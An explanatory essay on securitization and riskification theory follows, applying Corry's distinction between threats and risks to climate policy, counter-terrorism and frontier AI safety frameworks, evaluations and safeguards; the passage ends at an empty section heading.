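# Riskification and Securitization in the Governance of Frontier AI

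## What is securitization, and what does frontier AI governance consist of?

Securitization and riskification are terms from international relations for two ways of making a danger political. Securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat to something valued, so that an audience accepts measures outside normal political rules. Riskification, a term the political scientist Olaf Corry introduced in 2012 in response to securitization theory, means presenting an issue as a set of conditions that could lead to harm and governing it through lasting precautionary measures. Both appear in debates about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some speakers compare these systems to nuclear weapons or pandemics. Companies and regulators also publish test results, thresholds and risk assessments, in language closer to that of an insurer or a safety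 engineer.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory took shape in Copenhagen as the Cold War ended. Security scholars were then arguing over whether their field should cover only military force or also poverty, migration and the environment. Ole Wæver, a researcher at the city's Conflict and Peace Research Institute, criticized those who wanted to widen the field. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he argued that if every serious problem counts as a security problem, the word "security" soon covers all of politics. He also doubted the common assumption that more security is always better. The word has long been associated with defence and the state, so applying it to pollution or migration gives the state a leading part in the response, which may not be an improvement.

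Ole Wæver proposed studying what people do when they use the word "security". The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences, such as promises and bets, perform an action instead of describing one, and Wæver treated "security" as a speech act of this sort. In his account, a representative of the state who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use any means necessary to stop it. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and other scholars came to call them the Copenhagen School.

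Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* illustrates the parts of the theory with the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, President Emmanuel Macron declared that France was at war and that his measures were necessary to protect its citizens and the nation's cohesion. Macron was the securitizing actor, the person who makes the claim, and the virus was the threat. The nation and its citizens were the referent object, the theory's name for whatever supposedly needs protection. The citizens were also the audience, whose acceptance he sought. Curfews and lockdowns were the exceptional measures, actions that break rules that would normally bind the actor.

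Securitization works only if the threat looks existential. In Wæver's account, a security problem could undercut the political order itself, making every other question irrelevant if the state fails to deal with it first. The model is war, in which each side uses everything it has because the loser must live under the winner's terms. Someone who accepts that an issue poses such a threat has little reason to insist on the usual procedures.

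Macron's address on its own was only a securitizing move. Securitization succeeds when the audience accepts the claim, and different audiences may respond differently. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) takes an example from Paul Roe's work on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Prime Minister Tony Blair presented Iraq as a threat and failed to win the moral support of the public, but he still obtained the formal agreement of Parliament, which could authorise the war.

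The Iraq case also exposes a weakness in the theory. The 1998 book requires only that the argument gain enough resonance to make emergency measures legitimate, but it does not specify how to measure resonance. Balzacq and colleagues recount that one scholar proposed a change in policy as the sign of success, but policies change by degrees, so it remains unclear how much change is enough. Wæver's early claim that the utterance itself is the act is also in tension with the later claim that the audience decides. The later claim is more useful for studying AI. A public statement that AI might wipe out humanity is a securitizing move, and a count of such statements would show how often people have attempted securitization, but not whether any attempt had worked.

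The Copenhagen School claims that an issue becomes a security issue through the dealings between a speaker and an audience, and that its objective features do not determine the outcome. The coronavirus was just as infectious in Sweden as in France, yet Baele and Thomson note that Sweden resisted the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility. The same danger can therefore be treated quite differently, and the treatment itself affects who makes decisions and which rules they must obey. Wæver argued against treating environmental damage as a security matter. He wrote that security has conventionally concerned one will trying to override another, whereas environmental damage is generally unintentional, but he added that this made the damage no less serious. Similarly, describing a warning about AI as a securitizing move leaves open whether the danger is real and does not imply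 that the warning is exaggerated.

### Ordinary politics, and politics above the state

The Copenhagen School calls an issue non-politicized when governments leave it alone. Politicization means treating it as ordinary public policy, open to bargaining and to trade-offs against other goods, as when a parliament weighs hospital spending against lower taxes. Securitization takes the issue out of that bargaining and into emergency mode, and desecuritization returns it to normal political argument.

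Wæver developed the idea of desecuritization by studying Cold War Europe. Eastern European governments regarded much contact with the West as a threat to their survival, which gave them a pretext for suppressing it. Western politicians who pursued détente tried to remove some of these threats and pretexts so that disputes over trade or human rights could be negotiated. In 1989 the appeal to security failed outright. In Wæver's reading, the ruling elites had lost confidence in themselves, and nobody wanted to call for order when the final crisis came.

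The founders of the theory generally preferred desecuritization because they thought that emergency politics weakens democratic control and tends to feed conflict and escalation. Research on HIV/AIDS gives this worry some support. Baele and Thomson report Stefan Elbe's finding that the security label could raise awareness and release money, but also favoured national responses over international cooperation and shifted work from civil society towards military and intelligence organisations. Roe, however, argued that critics had exaggerated the harm, and Rita Floyd set out criteria under which securitization would be morally right. The disagreement also applies to AI, because if the danger is as grave and near as some researchers believe, keeping it within ordinary bargaining could be a worse mistake than securitizing it.

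AI also raises a question of scale, because the most alarming claims about it concern humanity as a whole. In 1995 Wæver insisted that the concept of security refers to the state and that "international security" had no settled meaning, but by 2009 he gave more room to the global level. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, observed that their school had concentrated on a middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups cast one another as threats, partly because audiences for larger claims are hard to find. They proposed the term macrosecuritization for securitization above that level, for example with humanity as the referent object. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, went further and proposed a security policy whose core value is the survival of humanity in the face of dangers it has created. Finding an audience remains a problem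 because no body can accept a claim on behalf of everyone alive, whereas a president can address a nation and a prime minister can ask Parliament for a vote.

Scholars of the Paris School, influenced by Pierre Bourdieu and Michel Foucault, hold that governments also treat people or issues as threats through routine bureaucratic practice, such as shared police databases and ordinary border legislation. In their view, this requires no dramatic speech or emergency decree.

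### The parts of frontier AI governance

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Few other organisations can afford the data centres full of specialised chips that training requires. A developer trains the model on enormous quantities of text, computer code and images, adjusts its behaviour with further training, and then decides whether and how to release it. Some developers offer access only through their own applications and paid programming interfaces, which they can later restrict or close. Others publish the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

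Frontier AI governance covers the rules, tests and institutions through which companies and governments try to steer the development and use of frontier models. Unlike a manufacturer of brake pads, who can test the product against a known purpose, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know everything it can do, because nobody programs its abilities one at a time. A skill that helps a programmer repair software may also help a criminal attack it. Developers therefore have to test their models to find out what they can do.

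A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Evaluators might ask a model to break into a mock computer network, find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or complete a piece of software that would take an engineer a full day. A high score is good evidence that the model has the ability. A low score is harder to interpret because the same model might succeed with better instructions, extra tools or more attempts, and careful evaluators try all of these before they conclude that it lacks the skill. Even a high score is of little use by itself for predicting how much harm will follow, because that also depends on who gets access, what they want, how the model behaves when it acts with little supervision, and how well the likely targets can defend themselves.

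Developers connect these tests to decisions through a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks usually rely on thresholds fixed in advance. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers stated safeguards. A developer could, for example, set this at the ability to give someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, given by likelihood and severity, above which a risk is judged unacceptable. A hypothetical example is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. Evaluators can test fairly directly whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but applying a risk threshold also requires estimating what would happen after the model's release,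 which is much harder.

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and run separate programs that scan conversations for signs of misuse. They may limit the strongest versions to customers whose identity they have checked. Other safeguards protect the model itself, for example against theft of its weights. Developers can also guard against the model's own conduct, for example by confining it to a closed computer system and recording what it does there. No safeguard works every time, and the risk that remains after safeguards are in place is called residual risk. Under a company's own safety framework, the company ordinarily decides whether that risk is acceptable, and it also writes the thresholds and runs many of the tests.

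Legislatures can turn voluntary practices into legal duties, and regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office supervise compliance. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ technical staff to test models and develop evaluation methods. They work largely through agreements with developers, and neither has a general power to approve or forbid a release. Independent organisations such as METR, a research non-profit, also evaluate models. Governments negotiate through the United Nations, the G7 and a series of AI summits, where they have mostly produced declarations and shared principles. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the officials who control exports of advanced chips also help shape AI policy, and they routinely deal with rivalry between states.

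Much of this governance is planned and repetitive, unlike Macron's address of March 2020. A laboratory may run the same tests on each new model, or a regulator may ask for a yearly report. A company that delays a product because of a test result breaks no rule that would normally bind it, so the delay is not an exceptional measure in the Copenhagen School's sense. Yet the thresholds use the language of existential threat, describing harms that include mass death and the loss of human control over AI systems. Routine paperwork can also be a way of doing security, as the Paris School's work shows. It is therefore unclear whether evaluations, thresholds and safeguards belong to emergency politics or follow some other logic.

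## What is riskification, and how does it differ from securitization?

Security politics can work through planning and precaution, without a declared emergency. Corry (2012) set out to explain how in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, responding to scholars who claimed that risk had in effect become the new security.

Those scholars were reacting to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when, according to *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025), interest in risk grew among critical security scholars. Some drew on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that advanced industrial societies produce their own dangers, that these dangers cross borders, and that a state of emergency may become normal. Others followed Michel Foucault and treated risk as a technique that lets governments act on an uncertain future as if they knew it.

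In Corry's summary, these writers held that risk widens securitization by leading governments to make exceptional measures permanent and apply them to dangers that are only potential, hypothetical or less than existential. An example would be a state that indefinitely watches people who fit a profile, though they have planned no attack. Corry thought such a change would be momentous and possibly harmful, and that the Copenhagen School had barely taken account of it in its theory.

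Corry refused to broaden the definition of securitization to cover risk because he wanted to keep the concept precise. If the definition also included possible dangers that governments handle through permanent programmes, it would fit vaccination schedules and building codes, and scholars could no longer use it to distinguish emergency measures, such as a declaration of war, from routine ones, such as a fire inspection. Wæver had made a similar complaint about the word "security".

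Corry therefore proposed riskification as a separate kind of speech act, with its own rules, advantages and dangers. Beck had described risk as a condition of modern life, but Corry kept the Copenhagen School's method and argued that a danger becomes a risk in politics when people describe it as one. Morsut and Engen (2023) write in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* that an audience must still accept the precautionary measures as legitimate, and that Corry did not identify who does the riskifying. The word is older than his article. They count Heller, who wrote in 2002 about the French debate over genetically modified crops, among the first to use it, to describe people presenting risk as the most suitable frame for a debate.

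### Direct causes and conditions of possibility

In Corry's account, securitization concerns the direct causes of harm, and riskification concerns the conditions that let those causes do damage. He calls these the conditions of possibility of harm, or its constitutive causes. When the sea floods a town, the storm surge is the direct cause of the deaths, but it could kill people only because they lived on low ground behind a weak dike and had no warning. Corry calls riskification "second-order" security politics because it deals with such conditions rather than with direct causes.

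The two kinds of cause call for different responses. In a passage that Morsut and Engen quote, Corry associates securitization with measures against "external and ungovernable threatening others". Nobody can regulate such an opponent, so the choice is to defeat it, deter it or keep it out. People can change conditions, however, and many of the relevant conditions lie within the society that wants protection. For example, a town council preparing for storms can raise the dike, stop people from building on the lowest land and install sirens.

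This also means that riskification does not require an enemy, so Wæver's doubt about treating unintended environmental damage as a security matter does not apply to it. A speaker can describe a weak dike as a risk even though the dike has no intentions.

The causal distinction between threats and risks holds in more cases than the one Lingevičius draws, which is mainly about time. On that account, threats demand immediate action and risks lie in the future, which is often right. But officials would call a hostile government's missile programme a threat even if it were ten years from completion. A broken lock on a laboratory freezer full of dangerous viruses needs attention tonight, yet it is a risk, because it could allow harm but does none itself. Causation also helps explain why riskification tends to produce lasting programmes. Defeating an attacker can end a threat, but low-lying land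 remains prone to flooding, and its dikes need maintenance every year.

Securitization presents a danger as an attack to repel, while riskification presents it as an outcome that certain circumstances would allow. The distinction does not depend on severity. A speaker who describes a danger as a risk may believe it could kill millions, so an AI company's safety framework does not become an act of securitization just by mentioning mass death.

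Corry's distinction between direct causes and conditions depends on how far back a speaker traces the causes of a danger. A storm surge directly causes a flood, but a climatologist might describe the surge as the result of warmer seas and the warmer seas as the result of burning coal. The same thing can therefore be a direct cause in one speaker's account and a condition in another's. This fits a theory about how people describe dangers, but it means researchers cannot classify a danger without examining what people have said about it.

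### Three grammars compared

Corry also wanted to clarify what logic ordinary politics follows when nobody has securitized an issue, so the comparison has three columns, for securitization, riskification and politicization. The grammar of a speech act is how a speaker has to describe the issue, the political imperative is the plan of action that follows from that description, and the performative effects are the measures that become legitimate once an audience accepts the description. The table below follows the version in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), which was adapted from *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024).

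| | Securitization | Riskification | Politicization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar** | Describes direct harm, in the form of an existential threat, to a valued referent object | Describes conditions that could lead to harm to a governance object | Describes an object as governable, meaning measurable and open to change |
| **Political imperative** | Defend the referent object against an external threat | Govern the referent object better and make it more resilient | Gain the most benefit overall by weighing the object against other goods |
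| **Performative effects** | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy or unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Justifies precautionary measures, including safety margins | Justifies trade-offs with other goods |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells label the middle column "risk-based securitization". Corry would reject that label, since he wrote his article to show that risk politics is not a form of securitization.

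The entries in the securitization column follow from the claim that survival is at stake, which puts defence ahead of the usual rules. Secrecy is on the list because an enemy could use published plans. The referent object stays as it is. For example, soldiers defend a city so that its inhabitants can go on living as before.

As Lingevičius explains Corry's argument, riskification makes the referent object, the thing that needs protection, the main target of the programme, and its safety depends on its own characteristics and vulnerabilities. Someone has to measure and alter these vulnerabilities, which turns the referent object into a governance object that officials can steer. For example, the Dutch coast is a referent object when the army fills sandbags to hold back the water, and it becomes a governance object when engineers calculate the chance that each stretch of dike will fail and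 planners decide where people may build. Morsut and Engen quote Corry as expecting "programmes for permanent changes" and list preparedness, adaptation and the construction of future scenarios among the usual tools.

The people who need protection therefore have to accept changes in their own lives, so a riskified policy can be more intrusive than its calm language suggests. Homeowners on a flood plain, for example, may lose the right to extend their houses. Morsut and Engen write of long-term "societal engineering", by which they mean guiding the public towards particular ways of thinking and acting.

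Safety margins are part of riskification because nobody knows exactly when a set of conditions will produce harm. Suppose an engineer estimates that a bridge can carry forty tonnes and sets the limit at twenty-five. The fifteen-tonne margin allows for hidden rust and mistakes in the estimate. A general facing an invasion has little use for such a margin, since the task is to stop the invasion altogether. A transport minister concerned with economic growth might regard the fifteen tonnes as lost freight and ask whether the caution is worth it. Under riskification, the margin is legitimate because the estimate might be wrong, even if most thirty-tonne lorries would cross safely.

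In both politicization and riskification the object is governable, but only riskification carries a presumption in favour of precaution. In ordinary politics, safety competes with money, convenience and liberty, and it may lose. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variations of riskification* that earlier research concentrated on the difference between threat and risk and paid less attention to the difference between risk and normal policy. The second difference is important for AI. A company that tests its models every year but lowers its safety requirements whenever they become expensive has the procedures of risk management but is making ordinary trade-offs.

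Real measures can be hard to sort into the table's columns. Baele and Thomson treat the French lockdowns of 2020 as exceptional measures, whereas Morsut and Engen present lockdowns and compulsory masks as riskification, on the grounds that the authorities explained them openly and the public generally saw them as legitimate. Openness does not distinguish riskification from securitization well, since President Macron was also open when he declared war on the virus. Lockdowns fit the table's criteria for securitization better, because governments introduced them as emergency measures and they suspend freedom of movement, which a government is normally bound to respect. A permanent standard for ventilation in schools would be a clearer case of riskification.

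### A biological weapon in three grammars

Suppose a developer tests a new AI model and finds that it could help someone with little laboratory training make a known biological weapon. The three descriptions that follow all use these facts.

A minister who wants to securitize the issue might announce that terrorists will soon use the model to kill millions of people and that the government has days to prevent it. The population is the referent object, and the terrorists armed with the model are the direct cause of harm. If the audience accepts this, it seems sensible to shut the model down by emergency order, seize every copy, search users' conversations without a warrant and forbid biologists to publish certain results. Each of these measures breaks a rule that normally protects property, privacy or free expression. If copies of the model were already on servers abroad, officials might consider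 sabotaging the servers. Concerns about losing the model's benefits, such as its help to chemistry students, would seem irrelevant.

A safety official who wants to riskify the issue would start with the conditions that would make an attack possible. The model explains the difficult steps, and a patient user can get around its refusals. Some companies that sell synthetic DNA do not check what their customers order, and hospitals would be slow to notice an unusual outbreak. The official does not have to name an attacker, because these conditions would help any attacker.

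The sensible measures then act on the conditions. The developer tests each new model before release, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, scans conversations for misuse and gives the full version only to biologists whose identity it has checked. DNA suppliers screen their orders, and health authorities improve disease surveillance and store vaccines. The measures have no end date, because later models may be more capable and new ways around the refusals will appear. The developer also leaves a safety margin. It might switch on its strongest safeguards when the model can help with half of the necessary steps, in case the tests have missed some of its abilities.

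Only some of these measures turn the referent object into a governance object. Vaccines and disease surveillance change the population that needs protection, much as dikes change a coast. Refusals and identity checks act on the model, which is one of the conditions that make harm possible. Corry's wording allows for both, since he wrote of both governing those conditions and making the referent object more resilient. But a safety framework that covers only the model leaves society as vulnerable as before if someone else releases a similar model without safeguards.

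A legislator who wants to politicize the issue would weigh the danger against other things voters value. The model that could help a novice make a weapon may also help a university develop a vaccine or a small company find an antibiotic. Parliament could make developers pay for damage, tax the most capable models to fund public health, or exempt universities from some restrictions. It might accept a slightly higher chance of an attack in return for faster medical research. Industry groups and patients' organisations would lobby, and the next parliament could reverse the decision.

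The differences are clearest when all three speakers face the same choice. Imagine two filters for requests about biology:

- **The lighter filter** stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks one of every 100 legitimate ones.
- **The stricter filter** stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks ten of every 100 legitimate ones.

The minister would reject both filters and withdraw the model, because even one successful request in a hundred could lead to the catastrophe. The safety official would probably choose the stricter filter, since the figure of 95 comes from tests and real attackers may be more inventive than the testers. The official would then keep measuring how well the filter works. The legislator would want to know how much more research the stricter filter would block, and might choose the lighter one if the loss seemed too great.

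All three descriptions could be accurate at once. There may be people who want to use such a weapon, the model may make it easier for them to succeed, and the same model may speed up medicine. The speakers differ in which of these facts they emphasize, which affects what information others collect. A government that accepts the minister's account will want intelligence about suspects. The safety official needs test results and reports of failed safeguards, and the legislator needs an estimate of the medical benefits.

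The same measure can fall in either column, so to classify it a researcher would have to know who ordered it, under what rule and with what justification. For example, a developer takes a precaution when it withdraws a model because its own published policy requires it. If a president used emergency powers to seize the same model, the public would lose access just the same, but the seizure would be an exceptional measure.

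### Had anyone securitized climate change?

Corry applied his framework to climate change by critically reading work that claimed the issue had been securitized. Security language about the climate was common. For example, Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, cite a 2009 United Nations report that called climate change a "threat multiplier". A threat multiplier makes other dangers worse, so in Corry's terms it is closer to a condition of possibility than to a direct cause.

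For Corry, alarming language alone does not show that someone has securitized the climate. Speeches that lead to emissions targets, flood defences and adaptation plans count as riskification. Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues, who studied British climate policy, cite Corry for the view that governments should concentrate on mitigating and governing climate change rather than treating it only as a direct threat.

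Other research supports the observation that climate alarm rarely produces emergency politics. Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, found that global climate debates often used apocalyptic images but usually led to more risk management and rarely to exceptional measures. *Emergency measures*, a comparison of terrorism and climate change, found that governments had justified and taken exceptional measures against terrorism but had done neither for climate change.

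Both works explain the pattern in ways that challenge Corry's argument. Methmann and Rothe argue that everyday risk management depends on larger acts of securitization, because visions of apocalypse make that management seem legitimate. If they are right, securitization and riskification may be logically distinct but still depend on each other in practice. *Emergency measures* gives most weight to ideology, arguing that governments' existing commitments led them to treat terrorism as an existential threat and to overlook the security implications of climate change. If so, the lack of exceptional measures might show only that attempts to securitize climate change failed.

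Researchers need positive evidence of riskification, such as lasting programmes, precautionary standards and repeated measurement, because the absence of an emergency is not enough to establish it. Mees and Surian looked for such evidence in 19 Dutch policy documents and seven interviews with policymakers and experts. They treated terms such as "probability", "resilience" and "precaution" as signs of risk, and terms such as "urgent", "survival" and "defense" as signs of threat. They also noted who was supposed to act. A role for risk scientists and insurers suggested riskification, while a role for soldiers and police suggested a response to a threat. Among policy tools, they likewise distinguished risk models from military surveillance.

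Researchers found signs of riskification in Dutch policy on floods, but not in policy on heat stress or drought. The flood programme shows that a government can build substantial institutions without a state of emergency. After major river floods in 1993 and 1995, a new committee and then a Delta Law led to a permanent Delta Programme, with its own commissioner and a fund of roughly 1.25 billion euros a year until 2032. The Dutch had been building flood defences long before climate change became a political issue, and officials then used climate change as a reason to speed up the work. Heat and drought come from the same warming climate but had no comparable institutions behind them. This contrast suggests that whether a government riskifies a danger depends partly on existing organisations, not only on the nature of the danger.

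Mees and Surian follow other climate scholars in placing risk and threat on a single scale, as weaker and stronger forms of securitization. Corry treats them as different in kind. The disagreement matters little for describing the Dutch flood programme, which scholars on both sides would see as a long-term programme that relies on experts and calculation. It matters more when conditions worsen. If risk and threat lie on one scale, an alarming event might gradually push a risk policy into emergency politics. If they differ in kind, that shift would need a new description of the danger and an audience willing to accept it.

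Barquet and colleagues studied climate adaptation in Dordrecht in the Netherlands, Halmstad in Sweden, and Stavanger and Bergen in Norway. All four cities had riskified adaptation, each in a way that depended on local institutions, attitudes to risk and memories of past disasters. The work was largely technical and took place away from public attention. Barquet and colleagues found that in all four cities it had also depoliticized the risks of climate change and drawn attention away from wider social questions. Corry had said that risk politics would have dangers of its own, and the loss of public argument seems to be one of them.

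Researchers have since applied riskification beyond climate change. Judge and Maltby applied it to European Union energy policy in 2017, and Lingevičius credits them with showing how existing institutions and power relations enable or constrain the response to a risk. He also reports that Backman's 2023 study of cybersecurity found policies that treated dangers from cyberspace as lasting and managed their causes over the long term, without invoking an emergency. Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen, in *Riskification and the production of threat*, compared an American government system for detecting computer intrusions with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism programme. They describe the riskification of cybersecurity as a move from pre-empting threats to governing risk. Lingevičius used Corry's framework to study the European Union's AI policy.

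## Can risk management and emergency politics be told apart?

Studies that apply riskification to real policies assume that researchers can distinguish it from securitization. Several scholars doubt this, and many of their examples come from counter-terrorism, where governments have spoken of risk while detaining people without trial and going to war.

### Exceptional measures in the name of risk

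In 2020, Clapton, a scholar of international relations at UNSW Sydney, used two of President Donald Trump's measures to challenge the usual distinction between securitization and the politics of risk. In January 2017, a week after taking office, Trump barred most citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States. In February 2019, after Congress granted much less than he wanted for a wall along the Mexican border, he declared a national emergency so that he could spend military construction money on it. Clapton argues that a logic of risk, which he calls "riskisation", underpinned both measures.

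On that usual view, securitization justifies exceptional measures and riskification justifies routine ones. Corry would accept that these measures normally follow from each way of speaking, but he defines the two by whether a speaker describes a direct cause of harm or the conditions that make harm possible.

Clapton's next premise is that the administration treated immigration as a risk. The travel ban supports this. Trump argued that war and unrest in certain countries made it more likely that terrorists would try to enter, and he suspended entry while officials reviewed how well they could check applicants. His argument was largely about conditions, and the order cited no particular plot. The border emergency fits less well, because Trump justified it by describing an invasion of drugs, traffickers and gangs, which is how people talk about an attack.

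Clapton must also show that the measures were exceptional, and the wall is his stronger example. The president used emergency powers to get around a spending decision by the legislature, which would normally bind him. Whether the travel ban was exceptional is open to dispute. *Trump's New Travel Ban Is Standard Security Policy* (Carafano, 2017) defended the revised ban of September 2017 as a continuation of the "risk-based" approach to travel that the United States had largely followed since the 2001 attacks. Immigration law allows a president to suspend the entry of foreigners, and the Supreme Court upheld the revised ban in 2018. The original order looks more exceptional, since it took effect without warning and stopped people who already held valid visas.

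The travel ban was clearly described in the language of risk, but whether it was an exceptional measure is disputed. The wall was more clearly exceptional, but the language used for it was mixed. Clapton concludes that the contrast between exceptional and routine measures cannot separate risk management from emergency politics. One good example would be enough to support this, and the travel ban order of January 2017 comes close.

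Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones raise the war in Afghanistan as a further difficulty. War is the model of emergency politics in Wæver's account, yet Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, analyse the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as precautions that governments used, alongside surveillance and detention, to prevent future attacks. The war in Afghanistan seems to follow both logics. The 2001 invasion was defence against an enemy, because the United States wanted to defeat al-Qaeda, which had attacked it, and the Taliban government that sheltered the group. In the years of state-building that followed, Western governments used soldiers to try to keep the country from again becoming a base for attackers, whoever they might be, which was an attempt to govern the conditions of possibility of harm.

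A defender of Corry could answer that officials who treat a group of people as dangerous outsiders have securitized them, whatever word they use. This is a fair reply about the border wall, but if scholars gave it every time, nobody could refute the theory, because any exceptional measure would count as proof that the speaker had been describing a threat. Researchers can avoid this circularity by classifying the description of the danger before they look at the measure and recording the two separately.

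### Certainty and time

Clapton proposes certainty and time as better markers. A speaker who presents a threat claims to know that the danger exists and is close, while one who presents a risk claims only that harm is possible at some point in the future. Morsut and Engen find a similar distinction in earlier scholarship, where a threat has a clearly defined source and a time frame, whereas a risk may come from many sources at an uncertain date.

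The advantage of these markers is that they do not depend on what the government does next. The travel ban counts as risk politics because officials were guarding against attackers they could not identify, and it would still count even if every court agreed that it was an extraordinary act.

Certainty is a less stable marker than it looks, because speakers adjust how much of it they claim. In the case of the 2003 Iraq war, a standard example of securitization, Aradau and van Munster observe that Tony Blair relied at first on intelligence about Iraq's weapons and later stressed how uncertain intelligence is. In a March 2004 speech, he told his critics that intelligence is not hard fact, and asked whether they would rather he acted and proved wrong or failed to act and hoped for the best. By Clapton's test, Blair justified the same war as a response to a threat before it began and to a risk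 afterwards. The test can classify individual statements, but it can classify a whole policy only if the officials behind it are consistent about how certain they claim to be.

Time is an imperfect marker because some threats, like the missile programme discussed earlier, are distant, while some risks, like the broken freezer lock, need immediate attention. Both markers help show how a speaker sees a danger, but neither can replace Corry's question about causes.

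### When nobody can calculate the risk

Ulrich Beck raised a more basic doubt about whether anyone can manage the gravest dangers as risks. As Aradau and van Munster explain his view, industrial societies treated accidents as side effects of growth, which experts could estimate and insurers could pay for. This arrangement fails for a nuclear disaster or a warming climate, because the damage may last indefinitely and no compensation scheme could cover it. Beck compared the attacks of September 2001 with Chernobyl, and held that the hidden issue in such a world is how to "feign control over the uncontrollable". He also expected that in a crisis, states and intelligence agencies would take the power to define the danger away from experts, and that simple images of an enemy would replace the experts' competing assessments.

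This is a serious problem for riskification, which depends on officials being able to measure a governance object. If Beck is right, the measurements are a pretence when the danger is catastrophic, and officials will drop the pretence and turn to securitization once a catastrophe occurs.

Aradau and van Munster test his claim against the insurance industry. Richard Hillman, an official of the US General Accounting Office, told Congress after the attacks that insurers did not consider terrorism an insurable risk. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which provided federal help until the private market could recover. Private companies nevertheless remained significant insurers against terrorism and passed some of the risk to investors through the capital markets. Aradau and van Munster cite research by Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle, who found that insurers may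 cover a danger that science cannot estimate if they think they can bear the likely losses.

This answers only part of Beck's argument. It shows that institutions continue to govern a danger after calculation has failed, but not that they control it, since an insurer can protect its own finances without making an attack any less likely. Congress has also renewed the "temporary" Act several times, so the government's role in the market has lasted much longer than originally announced.

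Aradau and van Munster argue that a drastic kind of precaution takes over when risks cannot be calculated. They draw on the French scholar François Ewald, who studied the history of insurance. Insurers need to know roughly how often a harm occurs, and the harm must be one that money can repair. A society that can compensate injured workers can tolerate some accidents in its factories. When nobody can estimate the danger and the damage would be irreversible, officials lose that reason for tolerance, so they plan for the worst case and treat any level of risk as unacceptable. They also shift the burden of proof by requiring proof that a suspected source of danger is harmless.

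Aradau and van Munster conclude from British policy after 2001 that exception and routine coexist within one way of governing terrorism. The government held foreign terrorist suspects in Belmarsh Prison indefinitely without trial. In their reading, it hardly mattered whether the evidence against a prisoner was strong or as slight as a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels, because he had to prove that he was no danger. Meanwhile, surveillance spread to the whole population. The Home Office's report on the London bombings of July 2005 found nothing in the four bombers' lives that marked them out, and if anyone could be a terrorist, officials have a reason to watch everyone. Indefinite detention was an exceptional measure, while identity checks and airport screening soon became routine.

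This evidence counts against a simple contrast between calm risk management and harsh emergency politics. But "precaution" covers two quite different policies. The precautionary principle comes from German environmental law of the 1970s. In its best-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". In 2000, the European Commission tied the principle to a "chosen level of protection". Both versions leave room to consider costs and accept some danger, whereas the detention policy left almost none.

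Corry's safety margins belong with the Rio version. An engineer who limits a forty-tonne bridge to twenty-five tonnes still lets lorries cross and accepts a small risk that it will fall. An official who applied the logic of Belmarsh would close the bridge until somebody proved that it could never collapse. But the first policy could grow into the second. If the possible harm is irreversible and the estimates are poor, a cautious official has reason to widen the margin and no obvious point at which to stop. Frontier AI raises this problem because the feared harms include the permanent loss of human control and the estimates are rough.

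### Apocalyptic words and ordinary measures

In Clapton's cases, governments use the language of risk to justify exceptional acts. The reverse happened in climate politics, where the apocalyptic speeches that Methmann and Rothe studied in *Politics for the day after tomorrow* mostly led to ordinary risk management.

Methmann and Rothe use the political theory of Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe to explain this, rather than calling it hypocrisy or a failure to follow through. Laclau and Mouffe held that groups with different interests can unite against something outside them all. On this view, the coming catastrophe unites people who would otherwise quarrel over energy prices and land use, and makes the routine work seem necessary. Methmann and Rothe compare this to the Christian church, whose everyday guidance of believers depended on images of the end of the world.

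There is a good case that apocalyptic language and risk management go together in climate politics. The further claim that risk management depends on such language is harder to show, since neither the early Dutch flood defences nor bridge inspections relied on it. It is more plausible that apocalyptic language helps when a programme is new, expensive and aimed at harm that most people have not yet seen.

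Oels (2013) argues in *Climate security as governmentality* that policymakers in the 1990s and early 2000s treated climate change as controllable and tried to keep greenhouse gases at "tolerable levels". Later they spoke increasingly of a "climate apocalypse" that nobody could predict in detail, yet they turned to the more modest aim of resilience, the capacity to recover from sudden disruption. She attributes this change to security experts, who expected governments to fail to stop the warming and so prepared for disasters, migration and conflict.

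Oels argues that calling climate change a "threat multiplier" did affect policy, by leading to routine preparation for disruption. In her view, other scholars missed this effect and concluded that security language made little difference to climate policy because they were looking for exceptional measures or tougher cuts in emissions. Official language can therefore suggest harsher or milder measures than governments adopt. The climate speeches alone would suggest martial law, while the reasoning in Trump's order alone might suggest only a review of visa forms.

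### Is risk a form of securitization?

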